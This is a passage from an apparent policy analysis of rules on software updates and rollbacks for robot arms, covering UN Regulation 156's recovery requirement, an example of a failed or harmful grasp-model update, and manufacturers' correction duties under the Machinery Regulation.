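The manufacturer will often have to apply again if the plan covers only small changes. If it covers large changes, the regulator has to rely on the test method, because it is approving versions that don't exist yet. Errors in the success detector or poorly chosen test conditions would then affect every version the plan allows.

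### A failed installation and a harmful update

UN Regulation No. 156 covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and farm vehicles that accept software updates, so it doesn't apply to arm 3. It is relevant because it explicitly requires a means of recovery. For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the functions it may affect, any effect on the vehicle's official approval, the conditions for installing it, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation.

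Under UN R156, if an over-the-air update fails or stops partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Summaries by Zastrow (2021) and in UL Solutions' *Software Update Management System* mention only restoration, but UNECE accepts either. The vehicle must also have enough power to complete the update and, if necessary, to recover. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156 and RE3* (2025) describes an earlier draft of them as a change to the rules on software identification numbers, so the recovery rule probably still stands.

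A similar rule for robots would help if the power failed while arm 3 was copying grasp-14's weights. The hash of the incomplete file would not match the record, and the arm could return to grasp-13 automatically within seconds. But if grasp-14 installed correctly and then dropped more mugs than grasp-13, the hash would match, the software would start normally, and nothing would trigger the rule. The team would have to detect the harm and then carry out the full rollback procedure.

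The law deals with harmful behaviour mainly through duties to correct unsafe products. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine doesn't comply must immediately bring it into conformity, withdraw it or recall it. If the machine also presents a risk, the manufacturer must inform the national authorities. Authorities can demand action on a dangerous machine even if it complies. Restoring an earlier version may be the quickest correction, but the manufacturer can choose another. In the United States, Tesla's faulty braking update of 2021 led to a safety recall.

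If an update only makes the arm less useful, for example because it drops more plastic cups in an area that nobody enters, these rules don't require anyone to reverse the update. The manufacturer or the factory has to decide when poor performance justifies a rollback.

The arm has to log a rollback as a change, and restoring safety software adds an entry to the five-year record. A rollback can also bring back a fault that the manufacturer was legally required to correct. The manufacturer should therefore specify which earlier versions an operator may restore, and remove a version from that list when it no longer complies.
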